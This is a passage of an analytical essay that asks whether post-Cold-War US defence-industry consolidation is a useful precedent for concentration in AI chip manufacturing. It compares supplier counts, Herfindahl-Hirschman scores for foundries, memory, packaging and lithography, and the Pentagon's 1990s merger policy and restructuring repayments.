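# Post-Cold-War defence consolidation as a precedent for concentration in AI chip manufacturing

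## The two industries and the argument that links them

The United States buys its large weapons from a small group of companies. When the Cold War ended and defence budgets fell, American arms makers merged with one another or left the business, and for some products only one maker remained. Production of artificial intelligence (AI) chips also depends on a few firms. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced processors that train and run AI models, three companies make the memory those processors need, and one Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Given this resemblance, one could use the history of the weapons makers to explain how AI chip production came to depend on so few firms and to predict how long that dependence will last.

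### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

The military service buying a weapon starts the programme by deciding which threat to meet, setting the requirements and paying for the early technical work. Typically, two companies then compete for the contract to develop the system. The winner turns the concept into a detailed design, builds the tooling and makes test units that resemble the production version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a major programme usually moves from development into procurement after a formal approval called Milestone C, and Congress then pays for it from a different account.

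From that point the Pentagon buys the weapon in yearly lots, for as long as 20 years, and it normally buys every lot from the company that won the development contract. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011) call this arrangement a franchise in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, a study by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. Companies compete only early on, often years before anyone sets a price for the production lots, and the Pentagon then negotiates each price with one seller.

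That seller is a prime contractor, a firm that contracts directly with a defence ministry for a whole weapon system and manages the suppliers below it. Once production begins, it is usually also the sole source, the only firm able or allowed to supply the product. The Pentagon sometimes pays for a second source, an independent firm that can supply the same product, or a working substitute, in useful volume. The newcomer must first go through qualification, the testing and redesign a buyer needs before it can use a new supplier's product. The two firms then bid against each other for the larger share of each year's order. This arrangement is the exception. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reported that 50 to 60 per cent of all contract money goes to contracts with two or more bidders, but that the usual range was 15 to 40 per cent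 for aircraft, ships, land vehicles and electronic equipment.

A franchise can earn a contractor more than a competitive market would. The contractor agrees to a fixed price for a lot, cuts its costs, and keeps the difference for a year or two until the negotiated price falls to reflect the lower costs. Dominy and colleagues, following the economist William Rogerson, treat this extra profit as a prize that induces firms to compete hard for the design and then to deliver what the military wants. The prize is not guaranteed, because a military service that thinks the price is too high can order fewer units or buy more of a different system.

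The American defence industry has one dominant buyer, the US government, an unusual market structure that economists call a monopsony. *Monopsony* (1973), by the industry's trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, described the government as the sole buyer of much of the industry's specialised output, with wide powers to dictate terms. Foreign governments also buy American weapons, so the monopsony is incomplete, but a company that loses a Pentagon programme may have nobody else to sell to. The Pentagon cannot promise steady orders either, because Congress votes the money each year. However, Congress has authorised purchases over several years for a few mature programmes, such as Virginia-class submarines and HIMARS rocket launchers, in return for a lower unit price.

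### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon and Microsoft also have theirs. The designer, not a ministry, writes the specification. It also finances the development, then sells the chips or, in the cloud companies' case, installs them in its own data centres. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes the stages of making a chip. Engineers lay out and check its billions of transistors with specialised software, supplied mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

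Most chip designers do not own a factory. They send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. TSMC is the largest foundry. Samsung also makes advanced processors, and Intel, which has long made its own, is trying to win outside customers. Foundries call each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and give it a name such as 3 nm or 2 nm. The number no longer measures any one part of the transistor. The newest node in production is called the leading edge.

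Foundries that make the most advanced chips print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine projects very short-wavelength light on to a light-sensitive coating on a silicon disc called a wafer, and other tools then etch away or deposit material according to the pattern. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. A factory also needs equipment from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. As Marciniak points out, access to one class of machine does not help a manufacturer that lacks another.

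The processor needs a fast supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory in one unit with very dense connections. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It is needed because the wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse to carry several terabytes a second between a processor and its memory, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. CoWoS places the chips side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. The early interposer was a single sheet of silicon. 蘇 (2026), in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*, cites research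 by the market analysts TrendForce in reporting that such sheets reached physical manufacturing limits as packages grew, so the current version, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges inside the interposer. Intel's rival technology, EMIB, also links chips through small silicon bridges.

Packaged chips go onto boards, then into servers and finally into data-centre racks. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the company's suppliers: TSMC and Samsung make wafers, all three memory makers supply memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. When demand is rising, Nvidia may secure capacity by placing orders it cannot cancel, paying premiums or putting down deposits.

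Nvidia is the nearest counterpart to a prime contractor, since it designs the system, sells it and coordinates the suppliers. But much of the AI chip industry's dependence is on companies below Nvidia in the supply chain, which fabricate the chips, package them and build the lithography machines. TSMC is more like a company that makes rocket motors for several missile builders than like Lockheed Martin.

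### The argument from precedent

The argument is a chain of five claims, and someone could accept the early ones and still reject the last.

The argument begins with the fall in the number of defence suppliers. According to the Department of Defense, the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 in 1990 to 3 in 2020, and the number making fixed-wing aircraft fell from 8 to 3.

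Consolidation looked efficient at the time because budgets were falling and factories stood partly idle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), an internal Pentagon study in 1993 concluded that the country needed only two of its five fighter makers and one of its three bomber makers. At a Pentagon dinner that year, senior officials urged company heads to consolidate faster. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, argued that two full factories were more efficient than four half-full ones, and put the savings from the merger that formed the company at $1.8 billion a year. In April 1998, Congress's auditors reported that they had found little evidence of harm so far.

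According to the argument, the United States also lost spare production capacity, experienced design teams and the option of turning to another supplier. Some of this was deliberate. Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 1998 that the country no longer needed to keep production lines ready for a wartime surge in aircraft, ships or tanks, because a war would probably end before the new ones arrived. He still wanted reserve capacity for munitions and spare parts. That kind of loss results from a decision about what to pay for, and mergers need not have caused it. The Department of Defense describes a slower mechanism, in which new programmes come so rarely that a losing bidder cannot afford to keep its designers and manufacturing skills until the next one, and leaves the market. Dominy and colleagues noted that after Lockheed Martin's team beat Boeing's for the F-35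 in October 2001, nine years passed without another contract to develop a fighter.

The next claim in the argument is that later demand did not bring suppliers back. American defence spending rose by half after inflation in the decade after the attacks of September 2001, but commercial companies kept selling their defence divisions, according to *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kodak, which built optics for spy satellites, sold that business in 2004. Defence specialists held 6 per cent of major programmes by value in 1989 and 61 per cent in 2024. These shares show what kind of company sells to the Pentagon but not how many there are, and the evidence on numbers is mixed. The Department of Defense cites research that put mergers at $10–11 billion a year when budgets were falling and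 $4.5 billion a year in the growth after 2001, so higher spending did slow consolidation. Even so, the department's table shows that the number of surface-ship builders fell from five in 1998 to two in 2020, while the number of aircraft makers stayed at three.

The last claim, that AI chips are following the same path, is the argument's prediction. A similar number of firms is not enough to support it. There must also be lock-in, meaning that replacing a supplier costs so much that dependence outlasts the conditions that created it. Reports on chip packaging suggest that this is still unsettled. In a forecast reported by 蘇 in September 2026, TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028 because it is mature and has a higher yield of working units. A month earlier, Liu (2026) reported in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*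 that Google's TPU would adopt Intel's EMIB while CoWoS capacity stayed tight.

### Where the two industries differ

Demand fell in the defence industry but rose in AI chips. A Pentagon procurement director spoke in 1998 of a 60 per cent drop in the budget. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to late July 2026, 117 per cent more than a year earlier. That is more than half of the $167.6 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon for all procurement in its regular 2025 appropriations. Falling demand gives firms a reason to merge and close plants, whereas rising demand ought to attract new firms. If chipmaking became concentrated in fewer firms while its market grew, a shortage of orders cannot be the cause, and more orders may not reverse it.

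The two industries also lost competitors in different ways. Weapons makers mostly bought one another, while foundries that fell behind, such as GlobalFoundries and UMC, mostly stayed in business making older kinds of chip and stopped competing at the leading edge. This matters because a government can block a purchase, as the Justice Department set out to do in 1998 when Lockheed Martin wanted to buy Northrop Grumman, but it has no transaction to block when a company decides not to develop the next generation of chipmaking technology.

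The two industries also differ in their buyers. The Pentagon can decide on its own to pay to keep a second supplier in business. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other chip designers compete with one another, and each would gain if somebody else paid to bring a new foundry or packaging line up to standard. But any of them can switch without waiting for the rest, as Google has with EMIB. This side of the market is also fairly concentrated. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Nvidia will account for 780,000 of the 1.38 million CoWoS wafers that major customers will want in 2026, or 56 per cent, according to figures reproduced by 华尔街见闻.

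The two industries also differ in where their main companies are based. The large American weapons makers are under American law and depend on American orders. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML are foreign companies with customers all over the world. The US government can influence them through subsidies, tariffs, export rules and diplomacy, but it cannot direct them as a main customer would. There are exceptions in both industries. Micron is American, and Britain's BAE Systems owns the American business that builds the US Army's Bradley fighting vehicle.

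### What each kind of evidence can establish

Supplier counts can show that a market narrowed and when, but not why, and they depend on which companies are included. In 2020 the Department of Defense listed General Dynamics as the only contractor for tracked combat vehicles, although BAE builds the Bradley, which is also tracked. The best-known figure, a fall from 51 prime contractors to 5, has a similar weakness. When Air & Space Forces Magazine used the same numbers in 1998, the 51 were the separate companies that had become part of five large groups, including major subcontractors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) refines a count by summing the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so two equal firms score 5,000 and a monopolist 10,000. Even a good index can mislead if it covers only one stage of production, because having two rival chip designers offers little protection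 when both rely on the same foundry.

Researchers who study causes try to separate forces that acted together, such as falling budgets, official encouragement, cheap credit and the rising cost of each new generation of product. This matters to the comparison because two industries can end up with the same number of firms for different reasons, and a remedy that works in one may not work in the other. Economic theory predicts a single supplier under certain conditions. One is a steep learning curve, meaning that unit cost falls quickly as a producer's cumulative output grows, which favours whichever firm is already ahead. Theory alone cannot establish how steep the curve is for missiles or chips. Case histories give the dates and costs of replacing a particular supplier, but there are few of them, and people tend to write up the replacements that went badly.

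Prices and deliveries help show whether concentration did harm, but the defence evidence on them is thinner than confident claims in the debate suggest. The Department of Defense acknowledged that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices. Dominy and colleagues found virtually no direct evidence that competition lowers the cost of developing a weapon, partly because the Pentagon rarely awards major development contracts without competition, leaving few cases to compare. Prices also fail to capture harm that appears only in an emergency, when the sole supplier charges its usual price but cannot make enough.

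Attempts to bring in a second supplier are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a buyer can end its dependence on the first. A successful attempt shows how much the change cost and how long it took. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, since the buyer may have given up because the new supplier could not meet the standard or because the old one offered a better price.

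## How few suppliers remain

### The Pentagon's count by weapon type

In its 2022 report on competition, the Department of Defense counted the American contractors for ten types of weapon at three dates.

| Weapon type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
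| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Every weapon category lost suppliers between 1990 and 1998. Over the next 22 years, four categories lost more, six stayed level and none gained a supplier. If a company counts once for each type of weapon it makes, the total fell from 62 in 1990 to 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, so about five-sixths of the losses came in the first eight years. Surface ships account for half of the later losses. The timing fits the argument from precedent, since the steep fall came while defence budgets were shrinking, and supplier numbers showed no visible recovery when spending grew after 2001.

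However, the table warrants some caution. The department took it from a November 2021 assessment by an office that had drawn on think tanks, news outlets, congressional auditors and a watchdog group. The table names the contractors only for 2020, so readers cannot use it to check who the 13 missile makers of 1990 were.

The department's list for 2020 seems to carry over some names from 1998. It counts Boeing and Hughes as separate satellite makers, but a merger chart in the final report of the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry (2002), a panel created by Congress, already showed Hughes's satellite business as part of Boeing. Counting them once leaves three satellite makers, not four. The list also omits BAE from the makers of tracked vehicles, so that count is too low.

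The launch entry is the most misleading. It lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had sold their large rockets through a joint venture since 2006, and omits SpaceX, which was launching military satellites well before 2020. The Pentagon did have two suppliers of large launches that year, but they were the joint venture and SpaceX. The word "expendable" may explain the omission, since SpaceX reuses its boosters. Even so, the total stayed at two only because a merger removed one supplier and SpaceX's entry added another, whereas the table seems to rule out new entrants.

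The aircraft figures have better support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* also gives eight military aircraft suppliers in 1990 and three later. *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry*, a RAND study by Birkler, Bower and colleagues (2003), likewise counts three, but compares them with 11 in 1960. If both sources define suppliers the same way, the United States lost three aircraft makers in the 30 years before 1990 and five in the eight years after, so the decline began long before the Cold War ended and then became much faster.

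### Where "51 to 5" comes from

The Department of Defense also repeats the best-known figure, the fall from 51 prime contractors to five, and names the five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. In a footnote, it cites the 2002 aerospace commission, whose numbers are less precise. The commission wrote in its summary of over 70 suppliers in 1980 and five prime contractors in 2002, and in its chapter on business that more than 50 companies had to consolidate into a "Big 5" during the 1990s downturn.

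The merger chart in that chapter names about 75 businesses, many of which were not prime contractors. Some were divisions of larger companies, such as IBM's federal systems unit and Texas Instruments' defence arm. Others served mainly civilian customers, including the aircraft makers Cessna and Gulfstream and the flight-chart publisher Jeppesen Sanderson.

Air & Space Forces Magazine published the same figure of 51 in 1998, four years before the commission reported, in a count that started from the companies of 1984. The magazine's five remaining companies included Litton, which Northrop Grumman later bought, but not General Dynamics. Two different sets of five are unlikely to have exactly 51 predecessors each, so the old number was probably attached to a newer list.

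All these figures come from picking the surviving groups and counting the businesses that went into them, a method that always shows a large fall in the number of suppliers. It leaves out companies that none of the survivors bought, and it includes companies that never competed with one another. For example, the shipyard at Newport News and the drone maker Ryan Aeronautical both became part of Northrop Grumman, but the Pentagon never had to choose between them.

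The Atlantic Council's *Just how politically problematic is concentration in the defense industry?* makes a similar point about the largest contractors. In 1959, all but two of the top ten earned their money mainly from aircraft, so each new aircraft contract drew many bidders. The 2014 list was more varied, partly because some mergers had joined companies at different stages of production. Such mergers reduce the number of companies without reducing the number of bidders for any particular weapon.

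Despite its mistakes, the table by weapon type is the better evidence for a comparison with AI chips, because a military service that needs a torpedo can choose only among companies that make torpedoes.

### Measuring concentration among foundries

Because the HHI squares each company's share, it gives large companies far more weight than a simple count does. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. A market of three equal missile makers would score 3,333, the lowest score possible with three companies, because any inequality between them raises it. The Department of Defense also reports that three sources make 90 per cent of American missiles. With that share, the score would be at least 2,700, even if many small producers made the rest.

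TrendForce publishes the shares needed for the same calculation on foundries. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reports its figures for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of revenue, Samsung 5.9, China's SMIC 5.4, Taiwan's UMC 3.9 and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2. The index is then:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,350

A Herfindahl-Hirschman score of 5,350 is equivalent to a market of 1.9 equal-sized firms. TSMC's 72.5 per cent share, a record according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), accounts for 98 per cent of the score. Including the other five companies in the top ten would add fewer than ten points.

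Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) highlights the contest for second place between Samsung and SMIC, whose revenue rose 20 per cent in one quarter. 蘇 attributes SMIC's growth to early stocking by makers of laptops and other consumer products, a memory shortage, and supporting chips for AI systems and servers. If SMIC overtook Samsung, the index would hardly move, and AI chip designers would not gain much of an alternative to TSMC.

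This market is also too broad for AI accelerators, because it covers chips of every generation, including the older ones that UMC and GlobalFoundries make. If only TSMC and Samsung are counted, TSMC has about 92 per cent of their combined revenue and the index rises to roughly 8,600. That figure is also rough, because both companies sell older chips too. Neither calculation includes Intel, because TrendForce's top ten does not include it.

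### The other layers of AI chip supply

In the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) calculated the HHI for other layers of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. The table below compares the main results with the foundry figure calculated above.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group, 2025 |
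| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | TrendForce, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Leader, about 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research, 2025 |
| Foundries, all process nodes | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 | TrendForce, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | TrendForce, 2025 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | ASML is the only maker |

Akimitsu calculates each score by squaring the share of each company that a source names and adding the squares. When a source groups small companies together, Akimitsu counts their combined share in the market total but leaves its square out of the sum, as if the share were split among a great many tiny firms. The score is therefore a lower bound, provided the named shares are right. Akimitsu also grades each figure by how directly it was observed. The cloud score gets the weakest grade, "proxy", because it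 uses shares of revenue rather than of installed computing capacity.

The packaging score is 90 squared, so it depends entirely on one estimate of TSMC's share. Squaring magnifies any error in that estimate, and a share of 80 per cent would give 6,400 rather than 8,100. The market definition is also a weakness. CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, so a market defined as CoWoS packaging will belong mostly to TSMC whatever its rivals do. Google's plan to use Intel's EMIB for its TPU suggests that at least one large buyer expects a substitute to work, and a share from 2025 cannot reflect that choice. Akimitsu argues that the boundary is not in doubt because a buyer cannot substitute around any of these steps, which is too strong for packaging.

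The lithography score does not have to be measured, because ASML has no rival. Akimitsu's sources for it date from 2021 and 2022, but their age doesn't matter as long as ASML has no rival. Old sources are a bigger problem for leading-edge fabrication, where dependence on TSMC matters most. Akimitsu gives no index for this step, only the statement that 92 per cent of it takes place in Taiwan, which is credited to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2021 report by Khan, Mann and Peterson. Yet a note in the paper describes this figure and the others in its group as 2025 market figures. A country's share is also a poor guide to dependence on a company, because chips that TSMC makes in Arizona count towards TSMC's share but not Taiwan's.

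High-bandwidth memory is the closest match to the missile market, as each has three makers. Its score of 4,174 implies shares of about 57, 22 and 21 per cent. Comparable shares are not available for the missile makers, and their score of 3,333 is only a minimum, so these scores do not show which market is more concentrated.

American antitrust agencies regard a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. Every layer in the table except cloud computing is above it. So is every weapon type in the Pentagon's 2020 column, even if the listed companies are assumed to be the same size. But on the same assumption, four of the ten were already above it in 1990: tracked vehicles, strategic missiles, torpedoes and helicopters. Those markets had few suppliers before Cold War budgets fell, and the mergers of the 1990s left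 them with fewer.

### Why the market's boundary decides the result

How concentrated defence purchasing looks depends heavily on how the market is defined. In 1997 Lockheed Martin received 10 per cent of the Pentagon's procurement money, and the top five contractors together received more than 25 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index for everything the Pentagon bought would therefore have come to a few hundred points, far below the level that worries antitrust agencies. But for tracked combat vehicles, the department listed only one supplier in 2020, which gives the maximum score of 10,000.

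A category can also be too narrow if the buyer is willing to meet the same need in a different way. Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said in 1998 that the department had used the prospect of such "dissimilar competition" as leverage in its F/A-18 and F-22 fighter programmes, and that missiles could compete with aircraft for some missions. For a weapon's components, however, the buyer may have fewer choices than the category suggests. A Pentagon table that the magazine printed that year listed three companies as able to build complete military aircraft, but only two as able to build the radars that guide an aircraft's weapons.

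Whether the index is calculated by company or by country matters just as much. Akimitsu puts the index for developers of frontier AI models at about 490 in 2025, which indicates many competitors. But Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample, and American organisations released 68. Calculated by country, those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000. Akimitsu's highest score for a mineral, 9,804 for gallium, is also calculated by country. It reflects China's 99 per cent share of world production, not the number of Chinese companies competing to sell gallium, so it is not directly comparable with ASML's 10,000, which describes a single seller.

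Even when a market is well defined, a high concentration score does not establish market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration may rise because an efficient company wins customers from weaker ones. Sellers in markets with similar scores could also have quite different bargaining power. A strong buyer such as the Pentagon can restrain a seller that has no rivals, whereas TSMC's customers compete for the same capacity.

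A concentration index also does not measure how hard it is to enter a market, because it covers only current suppliers. The launch market had at most two large American suppliers when SpaceX arrived, and its high score did not show that a newcomer could succeed. Similarly, a high score for packaging does not show whether Intel can produce EMIB in volume, which depends on its factories, its yields and the cost of redesigning a customer's chip.

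The number of suppliers also depends on when the buyer chooses. Three American companies could bid to build a new combat aircraft, but once the Pentagon picks a winner, it has only one supplier for that aircraft. AI chip designers are in much the same position. Before design work begins, Samsung and perhaps Intel are possible alternatives to TSMC, but once a processor has been designed for a TSMC process node, neither could supply it by the next quarter.

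## Why defence contractors merged

Most of the decline in the Pentagon's count of suppliers came between 1990 and 1998, when the defence budget was shrinking, Pentagon officials were urging contractors to merge, and companies throughout the American economy were increasingly buying one another. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributed. If government policy caused the consolidation, the episode is mainly a lesson for defence ministries, but if market forces caused it, something similar is more likely to happen in industries such as AI chips, where no ministry is urging companies to merge.

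### Budget cuts and the first mergers

American military spending rose quickly in the early 1980s and peaked in 1985. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, Hensel (2007) calculates that by 1996 total defence spending had fallen 35 per cent after inflation and procurement spending 67 per cent.

Contractors were badly placed for a fall on that scale. Mullins's *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes how they lost civilian customers to recession and foreign competition in the 1980s while military orders grew. The defence share of American aircraft output rose from 43 per cent in 1977 to 66 per cent in 1985, by which time the military made up 93 per cent of shipyard work. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, which later merged, had also taken on debt during takeover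 attempts. Even while the budget was growing, investors rewarded companies for selling their government businesses or keeping them separate, according to Acquisition Talk's *Defense industry consolidation geared up well before the “Last Supper”* (2022), which draws on a 2008 study by the analyst Barry Watts.

Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the run of buyouts and mergers from 1986. The Reagan administration stretched out weapons programmes instead of cancelling them, and Congress resisted when Dick Cheney, defence secretary under the first President Bush, tried to end some. In 1992 Donald Yockey, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a group of executives that production would fall, that mergers were inevitable, and that the department would not decide which companies survived.

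In two large deals that year, Hughes Aircraft bought the missile business of General Dynamics, and Martin Marietta agreed in November to buy General Electric's aerospace division.

### The Last Supper

In 1993 President Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of 20 or 25 contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who then ran Martin Marietta, described the evening on WBUR radio in *'The last supper'*. After the meal Aspin's deputy, William Perry, projected a chart of 16 categories of military equipment, showing how many companies the Pentagon expected to be able to afford in each. The number was two for six of the categories and one for another seven. The officials said the companies would have to work out for themselves who should combine with whom. The dinner became known as the last supper after Augustine called it that to a reporter the next day.

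Perry's forecast was much the same as Yockey's a year earlier, but Mullins points out that Perry encouraged mergers while Yockey had only lamented them. The Pentagon was also offering money by then, having announced in July 1993 that it would pay part of the cost of reorganising after a merger. Hensel dates the dinner to the same month, but Augustine places it in the autumn, as does Sapolsky and Gholz's *The Defense Monopoly*. If Augustine is right, the guests had known about the payments for weeks or months by the time of the dinner.

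According to an article published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes had pressed Perry to approve the money. Martin Marietta and Hughes had already made large acquisitions, so the policy was partly a response to mergers under way.

### How the restructuring repayments worked

Merged companies spend money on closing plants, laying off workers and moving equipment, and hope to recover it through lower running costs. The Pentagon had always paid its share of such costs when a single contractor reorganised itself, according to *Defense Industry Restructuring*, testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In July 1993 John Deutch, who had succeeded Yockey, extended the practice to costs that followed a merger, which he described as a clarification of existing rules. The Brookings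 article called it a secret reinterpretation at the taxpayer's expense, and critics nicknamed the repayments "payoffs for layoffs". GAO found that only about 10 per cent of the restructuring costs at five merged companies went on benefits and services for laid-off workers.

GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) describes how the Pentagon repaid contractors for restructuring after mergers. The repayments applied to flexibly priced contracts, under which the government's final payment depends on the contractor's allowable costs. A company that bought another took over the seller's contracts and could add restructuring costs to its bills if a Pentagon contracting officer first found that the merger would either reduce the department's overall costs or preserve a critical capability. In 1994, Congress began requiring a senior official to certify that the projected savings were based on audited cost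 data. For mergers after September 1996, it also required projected savings of at least twice the restructuring costs, with an exception for critical capabilities.

GAO compared the gains the Pentagon projected from seven mergers with the gains the Pentagon later estimated it had made. The figures are in millions of dollars. The projections cover 1993 to 2000, but the later estimates run only to August or December 1997.

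| Merger | Projected net savings | Estimated net savings so far | Restructuring costs paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 2,269.9 | 1,356.9 | 49.7 |
| Hughes and General Dynamics missiles | 373.3 | 384.4 | 121.4 |
| Northrop, Grumman and Vought | 216.7 | 95.5 | 17.5 |
| Martin Marietta and GE Aerospace | 149.1 | 126.3 | 71.9 |
| Hughes and CAE-Link | 113.1 | 23.5 | 13.8 |
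| Martin Marietta and General Dynamics space systems | 88.9 | 137.3 | 26.4 |
| FMC and Harsco (United Defense) | 50.6 | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| **Total** | **3,261.6** | **2,147.5** | **314.7** |

On these figures, the Pentagon had received almost two-thirds of the promised savings with up to three years still to run. But the savings were costs that the companies would have had without merging, and GAO told Congress that no accounting record contains such costs. The Pentagon had to estimate them, mostly with the methods that had produced the original projections.

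GAO's auditors confirmed that restructuring had cut the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. They also found that Lockheed Martin had credited the merger with some savings that were not due to it, or only partly due to it. The company attributed the loss of 1,153 support jobs in its missiles and space business in 1995 to restructuring, although Lockheed had forecast before the merger that the business would lose 849 jobs that year anyway. GAO thought this might have overstated the savings by $170 million. Lockheed Martin had also projected $489 million in savings from better working practices in the same business, and its officials acknowledged that they could have made some of those improvements without merging. Neither problem would have changed the decision to pay, because the projected savings were much larger than the costs.

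Savings were also slow to reach the Pentagon. After announcing a merger, contractors took an average of 21 months to use their lower costs in pricing new work. Meanwhile, the Pentagon awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts or contract changes, worth about $3.9 billion. Its officials could have added a clause allowing them to reopen the price later, but they rarely did. They used such a clause in an order for howitzers to recover $1.8 million of a $48.5 million price. GAO could not isolate the effect of restructuring on contract prices in general.

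The repayments look modest as an inducement to merge. The $315 million paid for seven mergers is less than 3 per cent of the $11.6 billion that Lockheed Martin later agreed to pay for Northrop Grumman alone. But companies decide based on what they expect to receive, and the Brookings article reported that Lockheed Martin expected at least $1 billion for its own restructuring. Even $1 billion would have been less than half the net savings that the Pentagon projected for itself from the same merger.

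### The large mergers and the refusal of 1998

The largest mergers came after the dinner. Northrop bought Grumman and Vought. Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and the new company soon bought most of Loral. In December 1996 Boeing announced that it would buy McDonnell Douglas. Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence electronics business of Texas Instruments in 1997, after the Justice Department challenged both purchases and made Raytheon agree to sell some divisions.

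Lockheed Martin then tried to buy Northrop Grumman, and in 1998 the Justice Department sued to block the purchase, with the Pentagon's support. The acquisition was the largest the department had ever challenged. The merged company would have received 28 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the government was mainly concerned about electronics. It expected the merger to reduce competition in aircraft radar, submarine sonar and electronic warfare. Northrop Grumman also supplied electronics for Boeing's aircraft, and Lockheed Martin might have restricted Boeing's access to them or chosen its own equipment for the aircraft it built. Lockheed Martin replied that the Pentagon could monitor how it chose suppliers, and that its F-16 fighter already used mission computers from Raytheon.

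The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, and the company refused. The two firms abandoned the merger in July, before the trial scheduled for September, so no court ruled on it.

Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, denied that policy had changed. He said consolidation could continue, but the government would block any merger that reduced its suppliers from two to one. Greenfield and Brady (2008), in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions*, accept that the policy may have stayed the same while circumstances changed, and note that the Pentagon also ended the restructuring repayments that year. Wilson (2001) reports in *Mergers & Acquisitions* that many in the industry took the decision as the end of the largest domestic mergers, although smaller purchases picked up again in 2000.

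### The case that policy caused the mergers

Sapolsky and Gholz give the usual account, in which the Pentagon encouraged an unprecedented wave of mergers when Perry told contractors at the dinner that budget cuts required a major restructuring. Many later commentators go further and treat the dinner as the reason the industry shrank.

The industry's dependence on one buyer supports this view. When that buyer says it will pay for only one maker of a product, the second-best maker has good reason to sell its business while another company still wants it. Rivals then have to respond. Hensel suggests that some companies merged because they feared being left small among much larger firms, and in 1998 the investment banker Denis Bovin was still warning that companies without a partner would be "left behind". Perry could therefore have started a chain of mergers with a few words, at very little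 cost to the Pentagon.

Augustine's account of the GE Aerospace purchase is more direct evidence. Antitrust officials were making the purchase very difficult, so Augustine went to the Pentagon and told Perry that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he should get the rest of the government to cooperate. The rest of the government then did. But Martin Marietta had agreed to the deal in November 1992, under the previous administration and well before the dinner. Perry's help may have decided whether the deal went through, but it cannot explain why Martin Marietta wanted it.

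### Mullins and the suppliers lost in the 1980s

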